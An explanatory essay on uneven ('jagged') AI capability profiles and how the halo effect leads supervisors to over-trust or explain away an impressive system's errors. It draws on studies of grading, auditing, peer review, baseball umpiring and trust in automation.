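# Uneven capability profiles and how supervisors explain away an impressive system's errors

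## What an uneven capability profile is, and what a supervisor has to judge

An AI model's capability profile is how well it performs on each of a set of tasks, usually compared with people. Current models have uneven profiles. The same model can outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Researchers call a system jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from those of people.

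An uneven capability profile is a practical problem for supervisors, meaning anyone who must decide whether to accept a system's output, including raters, reviewers, operators, evaluators and everyday users. Supervisors rarely know the whole profile. More often they have only a general impression, based largely on successes they have seen or heard about. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that a judgment about one quality tends to shift judgments about other qualities in the same direction, which they call the halo effect. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run many experiments on when operators miss a machine's errors and when they give up on the machine altogether.

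Two events in autumn 2026 show how uneven a capability profile can seem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", and a computer has checked every step. Less than four weeks earlier, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, published results from a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. On questions about voting, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026) also covered the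 subject for the US radio network NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

The set-ups were too different for the two results to be a direct comparison of one system's ability in two subjects. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, and the proof checker could reject faulty steps. The voting test took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and recorded whatever answers came back. Part of it ran through an API, the interface that software developers use. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson told NPR some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive for that reason. The nonprofit behind the test, Innovating for the Public Good, replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.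 It is impossible to tell from these two cases how much of the contrast comes from the model and how much from the guidance and checking.

### Three judgments about one wrong date

In one answer from the voting test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. An editor using Claude to draft a voter guide might see this answer.

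The editor must first judge whether the answer is an error. The wording doesn't show whether the date is right, so the editor has to know the deadline already or look it up. If the date is wrong, the editor must then judge why. Psychologists call the cause a person assigns to an outcome an attribution. Claude may be poor at election rules, it may have drawn on an old web page, or the developer interface may have lacked an instruction that the consumer app has. Finally, the editor must judge what the error implies for the next output, which depends on the cause and matters most for the afternoon's work. If a safeguard was switched off, the editor can switch it on and carry on as before. If Claude is weak on rules that change from one election to the next, the editor should check every other date in the guide, though perhaps not the arithmetic in the budget section.

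In its reply to NPR, Anthropic offers a cause that leaves one's opinion of Claude unchanged. Explaining away an apparent error means attributing it to such a cause. People often use the phrase as a criticism, but such an explanation can be correct. Here the nonprofit's comparison counts against Anthropic's explanation, although the comparison was internal.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. A voter who tells a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy, but goes to vote on the day a chatbot gave, has relied on it. Calibration is how closely a supervisor's estimate of a system's reliability at a task matches its actual reliability at that task. An editor who expects Claude to answer nineteen in twenty voting questions correctly is badly calibrated if the true figure is two in three, even if Claude can prove theorems in number theory.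 Supervisors of a jagged system therefore need many separate estimates of its reliability, though they would naturally form only one.

### Measuring jaggedness against people

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposes a way to measure jaggedness. The method starts with choosing a set of tasks, which might cover cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs customers use AI for. Each choice has drawbacks. For example, a list of human cognitive abilities is short and principled, but it can leave out things that a model does and people do not.

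For each task one then needs the average score of some human population, $\mu_i$, and the standard deviation of human scores, $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people differ. If the model scores $x_i$ on task $i$, its normalised score is

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The fraction is an ordinary z-score: the number of human standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the human average. The maximum and minimum clip it at a limit $C$, for instance 3, so that one vastly superhuman ability does not swamp everything else. The set of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

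$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z'$ the mean of the clipped scores. $J$ runs from 0 to $C$. It measures spread and has nothing to do with quality: a model that is equally bad at everything, relative to people, has an index of 0 and counts as perfectly smooth.

Morris and colleagues compare two of Google's own models with people. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both.

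| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The example uses only two tasks, to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a different pair of tests could have given almost any result. The mathematics score also compares the model with experts, while the visual score compares it with people in general. If both scores used the general adult population, the mathematics score would be higher and Gemini 2.5 Pro's jaggedness index would be above 1.50.

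Any general improvement was bound to produce some of the drop in the index from 1.50 to 0.91. AIME has fifteen questions, so the highest possible z-score on it is about 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to that. Nearly all the room for improvement was in the visual puzzles. The two tests also have different maximum z-scores, so a system with full marks on both would still have an index of about 0.47. The profile is therefore more useful to a supervisor than the index, because the supervisor's decision depends on where the weak spots are, and the index measures only how deep they are.

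People's abilities are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues use the average of a population as their baseline. They call jaggedness an anthropocentric concept, because a model looks jagged only insofar as its pattern of abilities differs from ours. They warn that someone who sees a model do one thing extremely well may overestimate how well it does its weakest tasks, as one reasonably might with a human colleague, and trust it too far. They do not measure how often this happens. This mistake is close to what other researchers call human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a machine.

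### Why benchmarks agree although each model is uneven

The same few models lead across AI leaderboards, which might make readers doubt that capability profiles are uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different fields, such as coding and mathematics, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

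An analysis of the scores themselves also supports this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. A single component captured about half of the variation. It looks very much like general capability, because it had a positive weight on every benchmark that contributed much to it.

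A model can be jagged even when one number summarises much of its performance, because these statistics compare models with each other, while jaggedness compares a model with people. Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro at both mathematics and visual reasoning, so the two tests rank the pair in the same order. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro performs like a top expert on one test and below the average person on the other. If we added a hundred models that improved in step on both tests, every one of them could have the same lopsided profile. A high place on a leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a model will do better than its rivals at a new task, but much weaker evidence that it will do the task well.

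The figure of 0.73 is also partly due to the spread in release dates. Some of the benchmarks have scores for models released years apart, in one case from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Most supervisors choose among models released around the same time, and Epoch AI expects that benchmarks may disagree more about those.

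Little variation remains after general capability is accounted for. The second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at acting on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. The top five models on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for what it calls a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and benchmarks rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. In the alternative, "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything. The difference matters to supervisors because success at one task is good evidence about an unrelated one only to the extent that the world is deep. The finding dates from 2025, when Claude models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, and a supervisor who still relied on it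 the following November would have been badly out of date.

The ADeLe Team, which developed a method of evaluation by "demand levels", raises a sharper objection to one-factor accounts. Statistical methods of this type find only the abilities on which the models in the sample differ. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the variation and does not show up, yet a supervisor would want to know about a weakness that all the models share. The results also change with the sample, and earlier studies of language models found three factors in one case and one in another. The team also argues that it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. This seems too strong. The two claims conflict if a factor is supposed to be an inventory of what models can do, but the statistics can only support using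 factors to describe how models differ from one another, and in that sense the claims are compatible.

The team instead fixes the list of abilities in advance. ADeLe has 18, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A rubric describes each level of demand on an ability, and annotators use it to score how much every test question demands of each one. The researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and these curves make up its profile. To predict whether the model will succeed at a new question, they compare the question's demands with the profile. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the method also explains why researchers disagreed about whether AI can reason: their tests demanded very different levels of reasoning.

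The predictions are useful but not precise. A common measure of their quality is the probability that a question the model gets right received a higher forecast than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 15 models, the ADeLe Team reached 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.73 to 0.85 for entirely new tasks. Calibration requires this kind of estimate for the task at hand. But the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is several generations old by late 2026, and the team is calling for new versions of the scales.

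### Why a user can meet more error than the average

Few supervisors have any profile of the model's capabilities. They have a general idea of how good it is, which can mislead them even when it is accurate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows why with a comparison to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the model has the answer. It has to interpolate over the planks between them, and long planks sag. Suppose that spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, the engineer's average makes the bridge look safe even though most of the walk is on unsafe spans.

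Statisticians know this as the inspection paradox. In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the model's knowledge consists of points scattered at random on that line with density $\lambda$. The correct answer drifts unpredictably as one moves from task to task (formally, it is a Brownian motion), so a guess becomes less certain with distance from the nearest known points. For a task $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error of the best possible guess is

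$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

which is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. Its average over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$. The average gap has length $1/\lambda$, and from that one might expect an average error of $1/(6\lambda)$. But a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, in proportion to the length, and the gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of $2/\lambda$. The error that users meet is therefore $1/(3\lambda)$, exactly double.

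Making the model bigger does not remove the effect. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Errors become smaller everywhere but stay just as uneven relative to one another. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise.

Gans's model can also be used to calculate the value of calibration. Suppose an answer is worth $1-\sigma^2(x)/q$ to the user, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the local error and $q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and not using the AI is worth 0. A user who cannot see the local error has to accept every answer or none, and should accept them only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$. A user who can see it accepts only the answers with an error below $q$, and so benefits even from a poor AI. At the threshold $q = 1/(3\lambda)$, where accepting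 every answer is worth 0 on average, seeing the local error is worth about 0.34 per task by Gans's formula, or about a third of the value of a perfect answer.

This result is theoretical, and the factor of two depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the evaluator's average counts each gap once. A benchmark that sampled questions the way users do would show the true error. The second is that users spread their tasks evenly, which they don't. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week and found that only about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. A programmer who talks to Claude every day may go months without encountering a gap in that area. The errors they encounter could well be fewer than the average suggests, and Claude's good record on their usual tasks would be a poor guide to how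 well it answers a question about where to vote.

### Where the weak spots were, and where they are now

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2026, reports the best-known experiment on jaggedness. The researchers gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On eighteen tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. On a task the researchers chose because it lay outside those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Morris and colleagues conclude that the line between what AI could and could not do did not match what people found difficult.

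Because the researchers deliberately chose a task the system would fail, the experiment shows the harm that misplaced reliance can do, but not how often it happens. Its findings about the system's strengths and weaknesses are now out of date.

By November 2026, the gaps in capability had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded that its jaggedness no longer consisted of simple errors or invented facts. In one test, he asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into an engaging website. Fable covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thinks the job would have taken people months, and neither he nor the other AI models he consulted found a major error. But the first version was joyless,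 and when he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells. Fable also explained confidently why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering Auden's own views. Each fault took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but Fable caught none of them unprompted.

Mollick could not tell whether these faults reflected a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness in the model. The editor can settle whether a registration deadline is wrong before considering the cause, but the two questions can't be separated for the bell game, because whether a fault counts as an error depends on what Mollick had asked for.

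His tests are one expert's experience with a handful of projects, and the claim about simple errors does not hold everywhere. In the voting test only weeks earlier, Claude got plain dates wrong. The set-up may again largely explain the difference. On the Auden project, Fable had separate agents compare its claims with the sources, and a quick question about polling places does not normally get that check.

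More systematic evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is known for its "time horizon", which measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment on 20 November with evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. On tasks where a computer can check success, progress is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. On tasks that call for judgment, models lag behind people. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

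Even at designing evaluations, some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, now rate as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's own staff would want to use.

According to MIT Technology Review, the lag exists because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever succeeds, works best where success is easy to check automatically, as in mathematics and code. Supervisors can also spot wrong answers most easily on those tasks. Where models are now weakest, there is often no answer to look up, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

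## The halo effect: real correlation and added impression

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying how the US Army rated its men. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, according to the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with flying ability, which the textbook describes as a highly specialised skill.

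The textbook's explanation is that judges tend to rate a man high on every favourable quality if they like him and low on all of them if they dislike him. This distorts ratings most when someone's abilities are very uneven. For example, a cadet who led well but flew badly would look like a decent pilot in the ratings.

### Why correlated ratings do not prove a bias

The cadets' ratings might have correlated without any bias, because clever cadets may really have been better leaders. William Cooper's 1981 review *Ubiquitous halo* divided the correlation between ratings into true halo, which comes from a real correlation between the qualities, and illusory halo, which the rater adds. The judges added a great deal to reach 0.67 if the real correlation between flying skill and ability as an officer was 0.3, but little if it was 0.6. Thorndike had no objective measure of either quality, so he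 could not say how large the effect was.

Ratings of two qualities can correlate even when the qualities are unrelated in the rater's mind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, describe a football player and a drama student who each rate other men for likability and good looks. The football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while the drama student likes wit and admires a lean, ascetic face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's two ratings will correlate, although the students favour different men and neither has let one judgment affect the other.

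For decades, researchers nevertheless treated correlated ratings as a measure of rater error. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt reviewed that practice in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) and found every major part of the standard view wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo error is common and that it does harm. They called for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. An index based on how similar a rater's scores are will penalise a rater who accurately describes someone who is good at everything, and reward one who assigns scores at random.

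Raters may also be slow to notice how closely two qualities are correlated. In Murphy and Reynolds's *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched sets of videotapes in which the real correlation between the rated qualities varied widely. The correlation in their ratings changed only a little, and it differed reliably only between sets whose real correlations were extremely different. If supervisors of AI models behave the same way, their ratings of a jagged system could look about as even as their ratings of a person, and they couldn't tell from the ratings that the system was jagged.

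Cooper listed several reasons why raters add a correlation. They may have seen too little of the person and rely on a general impression, or the categories may be too vague to distinguish. Some raters make little effort or do not know about the effect. Raters also forget details and fill the gaps with their beliefs about which qualities go together. Those beliefs can also affect a rating directly, even when the rater has plenty of information.

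### One lecturer in two manners

An experiment can avoid the problem of true halo by keeping the qualities the same and changing only the general impression. Nisbett and Wilson showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with his students. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust them to do the reading. The students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

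They also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most students who saw the warm interview found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and the overwhelming majority of the second.

The instructor may have smiled more when he was being warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. The silent interviews couldn't rule out a change in his accent, but the earlier difference in ratings of his looks and mannerisms must have come from what he said and how he said it.

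Nisbett and Wilson distinguish two versions of the effect. In the weak version, people fill gaps in what they know, as when they assume that a politician they like has agreeable views, though he says little about the issues. In the strong version, the general impression changes their judgment of something they can see or hear. Nisbett and Wilson consider their result an example of the strong version, but this is open to doubt because the questionnaire asked students how they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from the instructor. A harsh instructor's accent might well grate more over a whole term, so the students may have been making a sensible forecast. Also, unlike a stated registration deadline, a rating of an accent can't be right or wrong.

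When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent, most in both groups said it had made no difference. Another 56 were asked the reverse, whether those three traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said that all three had made them like him less. This is roughly the opposite of what had happened, although they may have been partly right if his looks and accent were unattractive to begin with. Most students kept to their denials in interviews afterwards, some heatedly. Even the researchers' explanation of the experiment did not trouble them, probably because each student believed they were the exception.

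Nisbett and Wilson conclude that we should be suspicious of a promise to judge each quality independently, even when the person making it is honest and disinterested. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether an AI model's reputation has influenced them.

### How far one ability should raise expectations of another

A success at one task can be real evidence about another, and the correlation between the two abilities determines how strong that evidence is. Suppose that abilities $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of $r$ in some population, and that scores are measured in standard deviations above or below the average, like the z-scores in a jaggedness profile. If the relation between the abilities is a straight line, someone who scores $z_A$ on the first has an expected score on the second of

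$$E[z_B \mid z_A] = r\,z_A$$

If mathematics and writing ability have a correlation of 0.5, a woman whose mathematics is 2 standard deviations above average has an expected writing score 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average. If both abilities follow a bell curve, she is better than about 98% of people at mathematics, and our best guess is that she writes better than about 84%. An employer who assumes that she is as exceptional at writing as at mathematics has added one standard deviation of illusory halo.

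The best guess can also be far off for any one person. Writing scores vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.87 here. About one in eight people with her mathematics score write worse than average, and another one in eight are at least as exceptional at writing as at mathematics.

Her mathematics should count for less once the employer has read something she wrote. Suppose the sample looks average, and such samples typically miss a person's true level by half a standard deviation, which is a variance of 0.25. The estimate based on her mathematics, 1 standard deviation above average, has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the sample is three times as precise and should get three times the weight. The new estimate is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 standard deviations above average. If the sample were perfectly reliable, her mathematics should get no weight. A reputation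 can therefore reasonably tip a doubtful judgment, but it shouldn't change a judgment about something the judge can see clearly.

The formula requires the correlation between the abilities themselves. An instructor who used the 0.67 correlation between the cadets' ratings to predict a promising officer's flying ability would be mistaking the judges' halo effect for a real relationship between the cadets' abilities.

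Correlations between people's abilities also may not hold for AI models. People's abilities go together partly because schooling, health and general mental ability affect many of them at once. An AI model acquires its abilities from training data and practice, and developers can train it heavily in mathematics without improving its grasp of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model in the previous section's example, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics. If the human correlation with visual reasoning were 0.5, we would expect a person with that score to be about 1 standard deviation above average at the puzzles. The model was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, and only about one in a hundred people with the same mathematics score would do so badly. This calculation is only an illustration because the 0.5 is assumed, but it shows how badly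 a correlation learned from people can mislead us about a model. Correlations between benchmarks can't replace the human correlation, because they only compare models with one another.

### Marking the same essay after a good or a bad talk

Several experiments have tested whether a reputation for skill changes how people judge a specific piece of work. In each case the judge might have missed a flaw, seen it and excused it, or given credit that the reputation justified.

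In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014), Malouff, Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 159 lecturers and teaching assistants to three groups. One group graded a good oral presentation by a student, another graded a poor presentation by the same student, and the third saw no presentation. All three groups then graded the same piece of the student's written work. Marks were significantly higher after the good presentation than after the poor one, and the third group's marks fell in between.

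The written work was identical, so its quality cannot explain the difference. We can't tell from the marks whether graders who enjoyed the talk missed weaknesses in the writing or noticed them and were lenient. Some of the credit may have been reasonable, because a good talk suggests that a student understands the subject, and that could help a grader decide what a muddled paragraph meant. But if the mark is supposed to be for the written work alone, the talk should not affect it.

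The typical effect in such experiments is modest. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 studies in which graders knew something irrelevant about the student, such as ethnic background, physical attractiveness or poor earlier work. The average difference in marks was 0.36 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen mark from the favoured group would be higher than one from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. No type of information, including poor earlier work, had a significantly larger effect than the others.

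Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, found that attractiveness did not bias judgments of students accused of academic malpractice. They suggest that halo effects at universities may be waning as people become more aware of unconscious bias. But the study tested the effect of attractiveness, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a record of good work.

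Dennis studied the grading of real student projects and found substantial halo among expert graders, but no more of it among supervisors who had regular contact with the student. This counts against the idea that knowing someone necessarily strengthens the halo. Grades for different aspects of the same section agreed more than grades for different sections, so a single opinion of the student could not explain all of the halo. A grader with no opinion of the author might still give a well-written section too much credit for its reasoning.

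### Auditors who liked the client's strategy

Auditors often make a strategic assessment of a client, covering its business model and the risks to it, before they examine individual accounts. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The halo effect in business risk audits*, tested whether the first step affects the second. In two laboratory experiments, experienced auditors saw changes in the accounts that did not fit what they knew about the client's operations. Auditors who had made the strategic assessment were less likely to adjust their risk estimates for those accounts than auditors who had not. Auditors whose strategic assessment was favourable were also less likely to adjust their estimates than those whose assessment was unfavourable.

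O'Donnell and Schultz conclude that the overall impression made auditors more tolerant of inconsistent figures. If the auditors noticed these figures and excused them, this would be the closest of these studies to explaining away an error. But an auditor who never noticed the odd figure would also leave the risk estimate unchanged. Some tolerance could also be justified, since an auditor who understands the business may know of an innocent reason for a strange number.

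The finding may not be robust. A later experiment in Taiwan used a different audit case with 40 experienced auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms, and found no strong evidence of a halo effect from the strategic assessment. But with about ten auditors in each of its four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### One manuscript, a laureate and a novice

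Peer reviewers showed a much larger effect. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance manuscript co-written by two of the paper's own authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so the reviewers could not be responding to a difference in affiliation.

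A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. They received the manuscript only after accepting, and each copy named Smith, Inoua or no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
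| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Part of this gap might be defensible. Reviewers rarely check every step of a paper, and an author's record is evidence about the steps they have not checked. Reviewers who recommend revision are also partly predicting that the author can fix the problems, and they might reasonably have more confidence in Smith. Reviewers who reasoned like this would have seen the flaws and excused them.

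The answers to the journal's more specific questions are harder to defend. Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings on all six, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can examine a figure for themselves, so Smith's Nobel prize should have very little effect on how they rate it. These answers look like the strong version of the halo effect, although we can't tell from the ratings alone whether reviewers missed faults or forgave them.

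The novice's disadvantage may be smaller in ordinary peer review. When the invitation included Inoua's name, the researchers who agreed to review were milder, and their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those for the fully anonymous manuscript. Smith's advantage remained. The experiment also used only one manuscript, and the effect could be smaller for a paper whose quality is easier to judge.

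Nobody knows what the right rejection rate was. The reviewers who saw no author's name couldn't be swayed by one, but they could still have been too harsh or too kind. *Seeing Stars* (Kim and King, 2014) illustrates the same problem with two imaginary scientists who make the same discovery. The famous one receives 100 citations and the unknown one 10. Fame clearly helped, but we cannot tell which number is wrong without knowing what the discovery was worth. Kim and King studied baseball because cameras there record the right answer.

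### Umpires and star pitchers

When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. A pitch inside the zone is a strike, which helps the pitcher, and a pitch outside it is a ball. Kim and King compared umpires' decisions with camera measurements for 756,848 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 Major League seasons. The umpires were wrong about 15% of the time. Kim and King measured a pitcher's status by how many times he had been an All-Star, an honour decided by fans' and players' votes and managers' choices.

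Umpires mistakenly called a strike on 12.8% of balls from pitchers who had never been All-Stars, and on 14.9% of balls from pitchers with five All-Star selections. They mistakenly called a ball on 18.9% of real strikes from the first group and 17.2% from the second. These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the pitch's location and type, the state of the game, and the pitcher's experience and record of control.

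Umpires made more of the mistakes that help star pitchers and fewer of those that hurt them. If stars' pitches were just harder to judge, we would expect more mistakes of both kinds. Stars might still differ in some other way that the model leaves out, because nobody can assign fame to pitchers at random.

An umpire who is unsure might have good reason to favour a pitcher who usually throws strikes, but umpires seem to have gone too far. For a five-time All-Star, the extra leniency adds 2.1 mistakes per hundred balls and prevents 1.7 per hundred strikes, so it reduces the total only if more than about 55% of his called pitches are really strikes. Across all pitchers, about a third of called pitches were really strikes. With that mix, the overall error rate would rise from 14.8% to 15.7%. Most of the extra credit on balls was therefore undeserved, though it would add less than one mistake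 per hundred pitches.

Umpires probably misjudged these pitches rather than excusing them. They decide immediately, and the league checks their accuracy by camera, which gives them a strong reason to get each call right. Kim and King also found that the effect of status did not change with crowd size or the importance of the moment, whereas it might have if umpires were deliberately favouring stars.

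Doubt about the call increased the advantage of status less consistently than Kim and King had predicted. Umpires missed 52.7% of real strikes about three inches inside the edge of the zone when the pitcher had no All-Star selections, and 50.5% when he had five. They missed almost no strikes down the middle from either group. But for pitches outside the zone, the advantage of status did not grow significantly closer to the edge.

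The kind of reputation mattered too. Stars with good control gained the most from balls that umpires called strikes. A batter "walks" to first base when the pitcher throws him four balls, so a pitcher who walks many batters is known for poor control. Among pitchers who walked about 15% of the batters they faced, All-Star status made no detectable difference to those calls. Nolan Ryan, for example, was an eight-time All-Star with a superb fastball who was notorious for walking batters. An umpire could admire such a pitcher and still not expect his next pitch to be a strike, because the pitcher's record of control was public and concerned the quality the umpire had to judge.

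## How success and failure at one task change trust in another

Supervisors of AI models, unlike an umpire who knows a pitcher's record of control, often have no record of the model's performance on the task at hand. They have seen the model succeed or fail at something else and must decide how much to infer from that.

In 2010, Keller and Rice described two ways an operator might trust several automated aids at once. An operator with component-specific trust relies on each aid according to its own reliability, while one with system-wide trust relies on all of them equally. Keller and Rice compared the two in a simulated flight task, in which people steered while aids of differing reliability helped them monitor gauges. System-wide trust fitted the results better, because people treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable ones beside it.

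It is even more tempting to form a single opinion of an AI model, because it does every task through the same chat window. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experimental evidence that people see AI agents as one unified intelligence even when the evidence suggests otherwise. As a result, people usually overestimate the agents. But if their first experiences reveal a weakness, they underestimate the system, so both good and bad impressions can spread to other tasks.

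### Which tasks an impression reaches

Soh and colleagues studied a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. They found that watching a robot succeed or fail at one task changed people's trust in it most for tasks they considered similar.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same question for language models, using about 19,000 examples of how people judged where else a model might succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks. The judgments were consistent enough for software to predict. According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), these people generalized from mathematics to physics, for example, but not to literature.

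Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. If people see a weak model get a simple sum wrong, they will use it only where they feel very sure of it, and it may do well there. If they see a stronger model solve a hard physics problem, they will use it far more widely, including on some questions it gets wrong. The stronger model can answer more questions correctly, but a larger share of the answers people act on could be false. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same thing can happen with any model whose successes lead people to expect more than it can do.

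### Why an easy failure and a hard success count for most

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these inferences by human projection. Their theory starts with an "ability model" of how we judge one another, in which a person has a single level of ability $\theta$ within a field such as mathematics, and each task has a difficulty $\delta$. The probability of success, $p(\theta,\delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that the ratio of an able person's success rate to a weak person's is larger on harder tasks, and that the ratio of the weak person's failure rate to the able person's is larger on easier tasks.

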